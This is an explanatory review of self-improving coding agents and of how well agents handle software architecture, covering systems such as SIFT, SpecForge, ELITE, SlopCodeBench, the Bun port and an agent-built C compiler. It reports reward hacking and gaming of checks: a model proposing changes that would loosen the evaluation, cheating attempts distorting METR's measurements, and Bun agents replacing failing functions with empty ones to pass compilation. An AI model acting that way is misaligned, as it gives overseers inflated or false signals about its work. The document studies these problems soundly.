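The calculation assumes independent results, but real candidates usually attempt the same tasks, which reduces the noise. Suppose every candidate always solves 30 of the 60 tasks, always fails 18, and has an even chance on the remaining 12. The true pass rate is still 60%, but only the 12 uncertain tasks vary between runs, so the standard error falls to 2.9 points and the best of 20 candidates scores about 65%.

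With a fixed set of tasks, however, a candidate can become better at those 60 tasks without becoming better at anything else, and running the same tasks again won't reveal this. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead draws its tasks at random, but Fu and colleagues observed that some agents then got high scores only because they had drawn easy tasks.

### A language model as judge

SIFT, a system built by Fu and colleagues, uses fewer benchmark runs by adding a cheaper source of information, a second language model that acts as a judge. The judge compares the source code of two agents and picks the one it prefers, without access to any benchmark tasks or results. SIFT compares each new child with up to ten of the strongest agents in the archive, which costs about 44 cents in total.

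To turn these wins and losses into a ranking, SIFT uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method from the 1950s. It gives every agent i a strength θᵢ and assumes that the chance of i beating j is

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

An agent with strength 2 should therefore beat an agent with strength 1 in two out of three comparisons. SIFT estimates the strengths that best fit all the comparisons so far. This lets it rank agents that the judge never compared directly, and assign consistent strengths even when results contradict each other, such as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

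The chance that agent i becomes the next parent is then proportional to

exp(−α·bᵢ − β·aᵢ) / (1 + vᵢ)^η

where b is the agent's rank according to the judge, a is its rank by benchmark accuracy, and v counts how often it has already been a parent. The constants α, β and η set how much each of these matters. With η = 1, an agent that has been a parent three times has a quarter of the weight it would have had if the system had never used it.

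Benchmark runs continue in the background. A new child agent first has to get through four easy tasks, then joins a queue for a 50-task test. Until the results are in, SIFT uses the parent's accuracy as a placeholder, so if the judge ranks the child highly, SIFT can create new agents from it without waiting.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the coding model, SIFT raised the starting agent's score from 14.2% to 35.1% in under five hours. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7%, and SIFT without a judge reached 29.8%. Three more runs with the judge ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. With a small Qwen model, SIFT scored 31.1% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 30.5%, a difference of one or two exercises out of 225. SIFT's main advantage there was that it used less processor time (224 hours against 347).

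Fu and colleagues also saw a real case of selection by luck. They ran one search with a judge and one without on TerminalBench, a set of long command-line tasks for agents. Each search scored its candidates on 50 tasks. They then ran the most promising agents three times each on all 89 tasks in the benchmark.

| Agent | Score during the search | Average of three full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
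| Highest scorer, search without a judge | 19 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Highest scorer, search with a judge | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| The judge's first choice | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |

The two highest scorers turned out to be no better than the agent the search started from. This is about what the earlier calculation predicts. If 20 agents with a true pass rate of 28% took a 50-task test independently, the best would solve about 20 tasks on average.

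The judge had found faults in the code that the score did not show. In the highest-scoring agent, the main addition was a component that checks the agent's work and tries again, but it was turned off by default. The judge commented that it "likely does nothing on default runs". The agent's new command tool also started a fresh session on every call, although it was presented as keeping the old one. The agent the judge ranked first had a tool that did keep its session, with time limits and a cap on output length.

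The judge's ranking of 20 fully tested candidates had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking. A weaker judge did almost as well overall, at 0.71, but it ordered only half of the pairs in its own top five correctly, which is no better than chance. So a weaker judge can steer a search away from bad candidates and still be useless for the final choice between good ones. Accuracy also depended on the input format. In the Polyglot search, the correlation was 0.68 when the judge received each agent's complete files and 0.40 when it received only the list of edits.

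These results come from one search per condition, and in SIFT's strongest runs the judge was a more capable model than the one writing the code. Using a stronger judge is a sensible way to build a cheap coding agent, but a company whose best model is improving its own scaffold has no stronger model to use. Fu and colleagues leave open whether a model can judge its own changes well enough.

### Judgement against execution

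SIFT still runs benchmark tasks and uses its judge only to prioritize candidates. *SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested replacing execution entirely with a judge.

Their system improves an agent's written notes on a codebase instead of its tools. The agent keeps a plain-English specification of what each function does. A model writes new code from these specifications without access to the original. The system tests the new code, and the agent uses the failures to find what the specifications left out. To create these tests, a model proposes inputs, and the system runs the original code on them to record the correct outputs. The final evaluation uses other tests that were not used in improving the specifications.

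Cheng and colleagues then kept everything else the same, with GPT-4o as the model, and changed only the feedback.

| Feedback during the search | Final tests passed |
|---|---|
| The final tests themselves | 94.8% |
| Tests generated by the system | 93.2% |
| A much smaller set of generated tests | 87.5% |
| Score from an LLM judge, nothing executed | 73.6% |

The paper concludes that a few tests make a better target than plentiful feedback from a judge. The judge's feedback raised the pass rate from about 41%, but by only roughly three-fifths as much as the generated tests did. Even the sparsest tests did much better than the judge.

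This is consistent with SIFT's results because the two judges did different jobs. SpecForge's judge scored each piece of code against its specification, and that score alone guided the search. SIFT's judge only had to pick the better of two complete agents, and benchmark runs later checked the promising ones. Comparing two agents is easier than assigning an absolute score, and a judge's mistakes do less damage when benchmark runs can catch them.

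SpecForge could also run the original code to get the right answer for any input, which most self-improving systems can't do. An agent trying to improve its own scaffold has no finished version of the better agent to run, so it has to rely on tests written by people or models, which have gaps.

When a model writes code from several specifications, improving one can break code written from another, because one function calls another and the model reads all the specifications together. An earlier method, DocSearch, accepted a change only if no function got worse. SpecForge keeps an archive of every version that no other version matches or beats across all the functions, so a version that gained on one function and lost on another can be kept and used to produce later ones. It solved 5.7 percentage points more functions than DocSearch on average across five models. The two methods differ in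 more than the archive, but when Cheng and colleagues removed only the archive from SpecForge, the result dropped by 5.2 points. A single score, such as the strength that SIFT calculates, can't preserve these trade-offs between functions.

### Merging changes without running the benchmark

ELITE, short for "Explore-then-Integrate", goes furthest in reducing evaluation. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues run no benchmark tasks while the agent improves itself, and they don't select a single best candidate.

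In each generation, a model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. Each proposal must include a concrete limitation, a way to remove it and the conditions under which the work is complete. The agent then implements each proposal in a fresh copy of the same parent, which makes the differences between the seven children easy to compare.

Scripts filter out child agents that don't work as programs. They check, for example, that the code compiles, the tools load and the child changed only the files it was allowed to change. They don't measure how well the child performs any task.

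The model then reads summaries of all the remaining children and the complete changes of a few. It looks for changes that complement, duplicate or conflict with each other, and for changes that add needless complexity or are half finished. Finally, it rewrites the compatible changes as a single coherent change to the unmodified parent. The merged agent replaces the parent only if it passes stricter checks, including a short trial of the main program.

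Merging two children can work better than picking one. In one case, the original command tool failed on commands with very long output, and it didn't report whether a command had succeeded. One child fixed the reporting and another fixed the long output. On a test command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed, the child with better reporting timed out, and the child that could handle long output didn't report the failure. The merged tool returned all the lines and the failure code. Keeping only the best child would have lost one of the two repairs, at least for that round.

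Merging can also remove a fault from a useful idea. In another run, a child let the agent's editing tool replace text that was similar to what the agent had asked for, which helped when spaces didn't match exactly. But when the agent asked it to replace timeout_s in a file that didn't contain it, the tool replaced timeout_ms instead. The merged version tolerated only differences in trailing spaces.

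Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two Gödel machines on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark in which OpenAI found many broken tasks. All three systems started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Only the two Gödel machines got feedback from these 60 tasks during the search. The finished agents attempted the same 60 tasks, plus 50 from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot that none of the systems had used. The scores are averages over three complete searches, but the figures for the two Gödel machines' task runs, hours and costs come from one search each.

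| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task runs in the search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE scored less than one task below the Darwin Gödel Machine and less than two below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, gaps too small to rank the systems on 60 tasks. It finished 8.8 times faster than the first and 3.2 times faster than the second, but those ratios depend on the set-up because the systems ran different numbers of parallel processes and had different stopping rules. Cost is a useful second measure, and ELITE also cost less.

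The other two benchmarks matter more because they test whether the gains transfer. The Gödel machines gained 27 to 28 points on the tasks they had practised on and almost nothing elsewhere. They had found changes that helped only with those 60 tasks, which is the weakness of a fixed test set described above. ELITE gained 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot. One of Ren and colleagues' variants supports this reading. It kept ELITE's seven children but selected the best by running each on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, for 210 runs per generation. It scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, the highest result, but did worse than ELITE on both other benchmarks. However, the experiment with that variant was done only once, and each transfer test has just 50 tasks, so a 10-point lead means five tasks.

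With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, skipping the benchmark lowered ELITE's score more. ELITE rose from 33.3% to 45.6% on SWE-bench Pro, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50.0% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 48.3%. ELITE again did best on the transfer tests.

ELITE probably succeeded partly because its starting agent had obvious defects. The agent's editing tool could only create files or replace whole ones, and its viewing tool cut files off after 10,000 characters. A model can spot these problems by reading the code, without running any benchmark tasks. The search also made most of its progress early. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first merged agent raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only 5 points, with two temporary drops. ELITE does not measure performance, so it did not detect the drops.

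Ren and colleagues also gave ELITE a harder test: improving an agent that people had already refined. They used mini-swe-agent, an established open-source scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. After ten generations, the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 71.7% to 83.3%, and its scores on the other two benchmarks had risen by 8 and 6 points. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it comes from a single run and the gain on SWE-bench Pro amounts to seven tasks.

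ELITE still needs some code execution. When Ren and colleagues removed the validity checks, the average result on SWE-bench Pro fell to 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's score. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, it fell to 51.3% and 45.3%, far below the starting scores. Reading the code was evidently not enough to keep broken agents out. ELITE also has no archive to return to, so if it merges an agent that breaks the exchange between model and tools, every later agent descends from that one.

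The checks are still crude. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined, the scripts rejected seven of 48 children, six of them wrongly because one check was too strict. But one of the seven children in the first successful generation solved only 3.3% of the benchmark tasks, while the others solved 77% to 83%. That child didn't stop ELITE because the merged agent doesn't have to inherit from any particular child.

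### When the agent learns to beat the score

Repeating a test reveals when a high score was luck, but it doesn't reveal reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, an agent may exploit a weakness in the test instead of solving the task. Repeating the test then gives the same inflated score because the weakness is still there.

Some changes raise a coding agent's measured performance (Û) without raising its real performance (U), even if nobody intends this. A loop that selects changes only by Û will keep them as readily as real improvements. The more candidates the system tries, the more likely it is to find such a change, and later versions of the agent then inherit it. If the agent can edit its own tests, it can create weaknesses in them as well as find existing ones.

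In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the model that diagnosed failures sometimes proposed changes that would have loosened the evaluation itself. The researchers had restricted which files an agent could edit, and they rejected every change that touched the evaluation code, so none of these proposals reached the final results. These safeguards protect the tests from edits, but they don't stop an agent from exploiting a gap in the tests.

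Cheng and colleagues checked for the problem differently. Their system generated its own tests, so it might have learned only to satisfy those tests. If so, a search guided by the final tests should have done much better. It did only 1.6 points better, which suggests that very little of the improvement was fake. Comparisons like this need a second, trustworthy set of tests that the system's own search has never used.

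Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and the two longer ones are far beyond the roughly 16 hours that its tasks can measure reliably.

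There is no obviously right way to score an attempt that ended in cheating, because it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. An automatic loop that counts these attempts as successes would favour any change that makes cheating more frequent.

ELITE relies on a model's reading of the code in its loop rather than on a benchmark score. This leaves an agent no score to exploit, but a change that only looks useful could still be kept. Ren and colleagues list safety among the things future evaluations should cover.

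### Does self-revision level off?

Even a perfect selection rule can only choose among changes the agent can produce. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) builds on this point in its argument about how far self-revision can go.

It starts from simple arithmetic. Let V be a measure of quality between 0 and 1, let V₀ be its starting value, and let ηₜ be the gain in round t. If every round brings some gain, then

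η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts with a score of 0.60 out of 1 can gain at most 0.40. At 0.02 per round, it would reach the maximum in 20 rounds, so over a longer run its gains must shrink towards zero.

The ceiling may be well below 1, because an agent with a given model and tools can produce only some of the changes that would help. Its progress levels off at the best result those changes allow. To improve further, it has to expand the set of changes it can produce. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think it can do this without changing the model's weights. In their example, an agent writes a script that isolates a test and saves the script for later rounds, which lets it check patches it couldn't check before. The weights still impose a limit that no scaffold can overcome, but the agent may be far from that limit.

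They conclude that AI companies, which mostly reassess a model's risks after further training, should also watch for changes in the scaffold if a new one can extend what an unchanged model can do.

The argument assumes that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set and that the weights impose a final limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state both assumptions but do not prove them. The argument also depends on how we measure quality. On a scale that ends at 1, going from 0.98 to 0.99 is a gain of only 0.01, although it halves the failures. A time horizon has no upper end, so this arithmetic doesn't force its growth to slow. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended goal would have no fixed maximum.

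ELITE's results fit the argument because performance rose by more than 25 points when the scaffold changed and the weights stayed fixed, and most of that rise came from the first successful change. But a higher pass rate could mean either that the agent can solve new tasks or that it solves the same ones more reliably, and only the former would mean that the set of tasks it can solve had grown.

According to the same analysis, picking the best answer from several agents may get a result sooner, but not a better one than the best agent could have reached alone. A majority vote could do better if the agents fail on different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents built on two Claude models, and on 23 of 55 tasks, more than half of the agents failed. In every round, there was at least one task that all 30 failed. Agents built on models from different companies might have fewer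 failures in common, but the team did not test any.

To measure levelling off directly, they gave these agents four attempts at each of the 55 SWE-bench tasks. The benchmark's own grader scores only the final result, so they wrote one that could score every round. Its first version failed 23 of 50 patches known to be correct, and they had to repair it and rebuild the set of tasks before they could trust the results. With Claude Sonnet, the best score so far rose by an average of 0.156 in the first revision, 0.068 in the second and 0.029 in the third. With the weaker Claude Haiku, the average gains were 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033.

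At least two things besides a ceiling could explain the decline. Tasks the agent had already solved counted as zero gain, so the average was bound to fall as the agent solved more tasks. The remaining tasks were also harder.

They also studied 401 sessions of real AI-assisted programming at their company, OnCorps. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of changed lines fell over the course of the session. On average, each commit was about 77% as large as the one before. Programmers also made the big changes first and polished afterwards before they had AI tools. In 9,395 sessions from that period, each commit was about 86% as large as the last, so shrinking commits don't necessarily mean that an AI-assisted process is running out of things to change.

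Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore say their data cannot show that a fixed set of reachable changes causes the levelling off, because the ordinary course of editing would explain it equally well. They also tested whether a stronger model can reach more useful changes, in which case more of the code it writes should survive to the end of a session. Sessions with Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet kept the same share, but developers may have given Opus the harder work, which would hide a difference.

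They propose, but have not run, an experiment to separate the two explanations. It would keep the model fixed and make its scaffold more capable in steps: no tools, then the ability to run tests, then the ability to search the code, and finally the ability to write new tools and keep them. At each step, the researchers would count the tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. If that number rises, the scaffold has enabled the agent to solve more tasks. If it stays flat, checking the weights alone would miss nothing on those scaffolds.

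## Why is software architecture hard to hand over?

The self-improving agents described so far score a change within hours of making it. That is enough time to judge a repair to a faulty tool, but an architectural decision takes longer to judge because most of its benefit or harm comes through later changes that nobody has requested yet.

One problem in SlopCodeBench, a benchmark for coding agents, shows how this happens. It asks for a program that searches source code, and the requirements arrive in five stages, or checkpoints:

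1. Search Python files for exact text or a character pattern.
2. Add JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by the structure of the code, so that one pattern can find every call to a function whatever its arguments.
4. Add rules that select parts of the code, and automatic fixes.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

The agent receives each request only after it has finished the one before. At checkpoint 1, it could choose either of these designs:

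```python
# Design 1: each feature checks the language
if path.endswith(".py"):
    matches = search_python(text, rule)

# Design 2: each language has a parser with the same interface
parser = PARSERS[extension(path)]
matches = parser.search(text, rule)
```

Both designs pass the same tests while Python is the only language. To add JavaScript to design 1, the agent has to find every place that checks the language and add a branch there. In design 2, it writes one new parser and adds it to a list.

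Suppose design 1 takes 2 hours to build and 4 more for each added language, while design 2 takes 8 hours and 1 more for each language. With n added languages, the totals are

design 1: 2 + 4n
design 2: 8 + n

At checkpoint 1, design 1 has taken a quarter as much time as design 2 and works equally well, so any loop that scores the two versions at that point will select design 1. At checkpoint 2, with two added languages, both designs have taken 10 hours. At checkpoint 5, with five added languages, design 1 has taken 22 hours and design 2 has taken 13.

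The right choice at checkpoint 1 therefore depends on how likely the program is to grow, which can't be determined from the code. If the program has a probability q of growing to five more languages and otherwise stays with Python, the expected effort is 2 + 20q for design 1 and 8 + 5q for design 2, so design 2 takes less effort only if q is above 0.4.

The delay also makes it hard to trace a failure to its cause. If adding Java breaks the program, the tests fail on that change, so an automatic loop will reject it and keep the design from checkpoint 1, even though that design caused the failure. By then the agent has also made many other decisions that could be responsible.

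To compare two designs fairly, someone would have to build both and make the same later changes to each. Developers could run the old and new search tools on the same 50 bug reports, but a company almost never maintains two versions of a product for a year just to compare their designs. Its code history contains only the design it chose, so an agent that learns from this history can't learn how the other design would have performed.

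Many of the relevant facts are also not written down. An engineer may know that a customer's script depends on the order of the output, or that the company plans to drop Java. Maintainers sometimes use knowledge like this when they reject a patch that passes the tests. An agent that has only the code and the tests has to guess at these facts.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure these delayed consequences. The revised version tests 15 models on 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. The agent starts each problem with an empty folder and keeps extending its own code, so its earlier decisions affect its later work. At each new checkpoint, it gets the existing code but not the conversation from previous checkpoints.

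The specifications describe what the program must do at its command line or web interface and leave the internal structure to the agent. All the tests are hidden. A visible test that imports a particular function, like the pylint test that required get_annotation, would reveal part of the design.

The benchmark has three main scores. A checkpoint counts as strictly solved if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated score ignores the earlier tests, and the core score counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows.

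No agent solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, 14.8% (29 of the 196 checkpoints), and the best isolated score, 28.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best core score, 67.3%. So the strongest agents usually built the main features but rarely got everything right.

These scores don't measure architecture alone. One mistake at checkpoint 2 can make the agent fail the strict test at every later checkpoint, even if its design is good. Many hidden tests check edge cases that the agent has to infer from the specification. Orlanski and colleagues also removed problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt, which lowers the scores.

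Across the models in SlopCodeBench, the share of solutions that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost per checkpoint grew 2.2-fold. Accumulated bad design could explain this, but so could harder requirements. For example, searching by code structure is harder than searching for text. Separating the two explanations would require starting some agents on the last checkpoint with a well-designed program and comparing the results, but SlopCodeBench always has agents build on their own code.

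### Measuring how code decays

Orlanski and colleagues measured the code itself in two ways. The first measure, structural erosion, captures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It starts by giving each function f a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is cyclomatic complexity (the count of routes through the function) and SLOC is the number of lines of code. Erosion is then the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

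erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions)

For example, suppose a program has three functions. One has 100 lines and a complexity of 20, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. The other two each have 25 lines and a complexity of 5, so each has a mass of 5 × √25 = 25. Only the large function is above the limit, so erosion is 200 / 250 = 0.8.

High erosion often points to a real problem. In one solution to the code-search problem, the function find_matches_in_file() had grown to 117 lines by checkpoint 5 and contained separate branches for every kind of rule. On another problem, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By checkpoint 8, the function had 240 lines and seven times the complexity. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop and written nearly identical pairs of branches for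 seven options instead of moving the shared logic into a helper function.

But like average complexity, erosion can fall without the design improving. If an agent cuts the 100-line function into pieces, each with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion drops to 0, although adding a language may still mean editing every piece. A loop that selected for low erosion would reward this split as much as a real redesign.

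The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. If a 100-line program has 30 wasteful lines and 20 duplicated lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 0.4.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions at or above the complexity limit rose from 3.6 to 23.7. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 commits from each of 473 open-source Python projects.

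| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose in | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity rose in | 75.5% | 68% |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

Human code decays too, and verbosity rises almost as often in human projects as in the agents' runs. The two differ more clearly in how much the code has decayed and how fast. The speeds are only roughly comparable, though, because each agent step adds a whole set of new features, while a step in a human project is the gap between two sampled commits. The agents' programs were also new, whereas the human projects had lasted long enough for someone to maintain them.

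Erosion barely predicted whether the next checkpoint would succeed. Its correlation was −0.018 with the next checkpoint's pass rate and 0.167 with that checkpoint's cost. The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Changing the complexity limit or the weight given to length made little difference. SlopCodeBench therefore shows that agents write increasingly tangled code, but it doesn't show that the tangling made their later changes fail. The longest problems have only eight checkpoints, and the damage may take longer to appear.

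### Better prompts and newer models

Orlanski and colleagues tested two prompts meant to produce cleaner code, each with three GPT models. One listed habits to avoid, such as very large functions, long chains of conditions and variables used only once. With the other, the agent had to plan before writing code.

Prompting GPT-5.5 with the list of bad habits lowered average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The code started out cleaner but in most cases kept getting worse at a similar rate. With this prompt, GPT-5.4's code instead improved from start to finish. The two prompts raised costs by 12.1% on average.

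The cleaner code also passed fewer tests. GPT-5.5's strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the list of bad habits and to 8.2% with planning, a loss of 11 to 13 checkpoints. The other two models lost fewer or none. The list also named several of the patterns that the two measures count, so part of the improvement may only reflect the agent avoiding those patterns.

Newer models have done only slightly better on the strict score. On the benchmark's leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra solved 16.3% of checkpoints, three checkpoints more than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best isolated score, 32.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the best core score, 74.0%. Progress has been slow compared with other coding benchmarks, where models improved greatly over the same period, but it is hard to know how much of this is due to design. Tests that reject correct programs could also hold the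 scores down, as they did on SWE-bench, and the strict score is especially sensitive to them.

The leaderboard figures for code quality are mixed. Claude Fable 5.1 had an erosion of 0.47, about the same as GPT-5.5 and still above the human average of 0.34. Some models improved with more effort. Opus 5.5's erosion, for example, fell from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at very high effort. The figures for GPT-6 Astra are inconsistent. Its verbosity is listed as 0.16, which would be below the human average, but 83% of its lines are listed as matching a wasteful pattern. Verbosity should include every such line, so at least one of those columns doesn't follow the stated definition.

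A second benchmark suggests that code can do well on these measures and still have a design that reviewers dislike. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a basic score for each model, which leaves out design preferences, and a "tasteful" score, which includes them. Claude Fable 5 had a basic score of 46.5% and the highest tasteful score, 29.1%. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic score, 56.8%, but a tasteful score of only 15.9%, even though it had the lowest erosion and verbosity of all 15 models in SlopCodeBench, which uses different tasks. The tasteful score is also a proxy, because it measures what a judge prefers now and not how the code holds up after years of changes.

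### A port that kept its design

Agents have nevertheless completed very large projects. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Anthropic, whose AI agent Claude Code depends on Bun, bought it in December 2025.

Sumner wanted to get rid of a recurring class of memory bugs. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves, and they sometimes forget or do it twice. Rust releases much of it automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that would use memory incorrectly.

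In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that he made two large decisions before the agents began. He would translate everything at once, and the new code would keep the old architecture and look like a direct translation. He writes that "everything else is tactics". He then spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and this became a written guide. Agents wrote a second guide to how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.

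About 64 agents worked at a time. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another fixed them. The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which Sumner's team had written in TypeScript, so it worked on the Rust version without translation. On one system, the suite ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. The Rust version passed the whole suite on six platforms within 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

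The agents did change one part of the architecture. The Zig code compiled as a single unit, and Sumner wanted about 100 separate units so that the Rust version would compile faster. Units can't depend on each other in a circle, so the agents had to work out where code should move, write a plan and carry it out. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which they fixed. This was design work, but a person had set the goal, and the compiler detected every circular dependency. No such check could tell the agents whether the boundaries between units would be convenient in a year's time.

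People also had to correct the process. When the agents had to get every unit to compile, some replaced failing functions with empty ones. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and this stopped within a few hours.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team fixed, and it repaired 128 bugs from the old version. Sumner works for Anthropic, but outsiders can check some of his account. Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been released, which supports the claim that Claude Code already uses the Rust version.

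The project also weakens the assumption that early architectural decisions are too hard to reverse. Sumner says that until very recently the choice of language was a one-way decision for a project like Bun. If agents can reverse such a decision in 11 days, choosing badly at the start matters less. So far, though, this applies to a rewrite that left the program's behaviour and its division into parts mostly unchanged. Switching the code-search program from design 1 to design 2 would change the parts, and the agent would have no existing code with the new structure to translate.

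### A compiler with a familiar design

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave agents more freedom. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, from scratch. In two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust that could compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

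Each agent picked a task, claimed it by writing a small file and merged its work when it finished. No agent was in charge. Carlini assigned one agent to remove duplicated code and another to criticize the overall design and restructure it.

He put most of his effort into the tests and the surrounding set-up. He found existing test suites and added checks when he noticed new kinds of mistakes. He also specified part of the design, including the intermediate form between source code and machine code. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux kernel, he used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. He had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the smaller set of files, and different agents could work on different sets.

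The agents also had decades of published compiler design in their training data. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He found that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture, which closely followed LLVM's. He compared the result to a competent textbook implementation by a strong undergraduate team and credited the agents with keeping the design coherent across its parts.

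He also found choices that seemed meant to pass tests rather than build general abstractions, and he doubted that the compiler would work well far beyond its test suite. Carlini's experience supports this. Near the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked before. He added stricter automatic checks and tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, but several persisted. The compiled code ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.

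Poor architecture causes this sort of trouble, but the trouble may also reflect the limits of the model. When Carlini gave the same project to earlier models, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Each model got further than the last, so the point where Opus 4.6 got stuck is unlikely to be a permanent limit.

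The two projects and SlopCodeBench differ in how much they gave the agents at the start:

| | Internal design | Tests | Existing program to compare with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Mostly kept from the Zig version | Almost 1.4 million checks | The Zig version | In use, with 19 known regressions, all fixed |
| C compiler | Partly specified, otherwise close to LLVM | Existing suites, extended by Carlini | GCC | Compiles Linux, but later changes often broke it |
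| SlopCodeBench | Left to the agent | Hidden | None | At best 16.3% of checkpoints strictly solved |

The agents did worse when they inherited less. That fits the idea that design is the harder part, but three cases can't prove it, especially since they differed in model, standard of success and effort. SlopCodeBench allowed two hours per checkpoint, and GPT-5.5 spent an average of $1.51 on each. An agent with the compiler project's budget could afford to throw away a bad design and start again.

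### Whether training can supply the judgement

Lattner thinks people will keep doing this part of the work. He argues that a model can improve its code when a test defines success, but a new abstraction has no test suite yet, and good design is hard to quantify. He saw nothing novel in the compiler. He expects AI to take over implementation while direction and responsibility remain "fundamentally human".

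His review is good evidence of what Opus 4.6 did in early 2026. The argument from missing tests is weaker than it seems, because human designers don't have those tests either. They can't observe future requirements and can rarely compare the design they chose with the one they rejected. They learn over many years from projects that went well or badly. If people can develop judgement from such delayed and incomplete feedback, it must be possible in principle for a machine to do so too, though it may need more examples.

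Agents can also get feedback that people can't. A training system could have an agent write eight versions of checkpoint 1 of the code-search problem, then have it continue each version four times through the remaining checkpoints. It could estimate the value of a first version y as

V(y) ≈ (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄) / 4

where each S is the share of later tests that one continuation passes. Because every first version faces the same later requirements, the rejected alternatives do get built. Averaging several continuations also helps to separate the effect of the early design from that of a later mistake. This takes 8 + 8 × 4 × 4 = 136 checkpoints, which would cost about $205 at GPT-5.5's average price. No company could run its engineers through the same year 32 times.

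SlopCodeBench only evaluates models, so it doesn't show that this training would work. An agent might learn which kinds of extension are common in the benchmark, such as support for more languages, and add flexible interfaces to programs that will never need them. Training on a wide range of projects would reduce this problem.

Longer tasks with automatic scores already exist. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark from September 2026 with 34 tasks of up to 20 hours each. One task is to write a new version of the version-control program git in Zig. Git already defines what the new program should do, which makes success easier to measure but also makes the task closer to the Bun port than to the open design problem.

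Another approach is to expose the problems caused by a bad design sooner. Snorkel AI also lists LibraryDesignBench, which measures how well agents design libraries that other agents can use. If the interface is confusing, those agents should fail right away, rather than a developer struggling with it later. Opus 5.5 leads with 48.9%. A library that is easy for agents to use may not be easy for people, but that may matter less for software that agents maintain.

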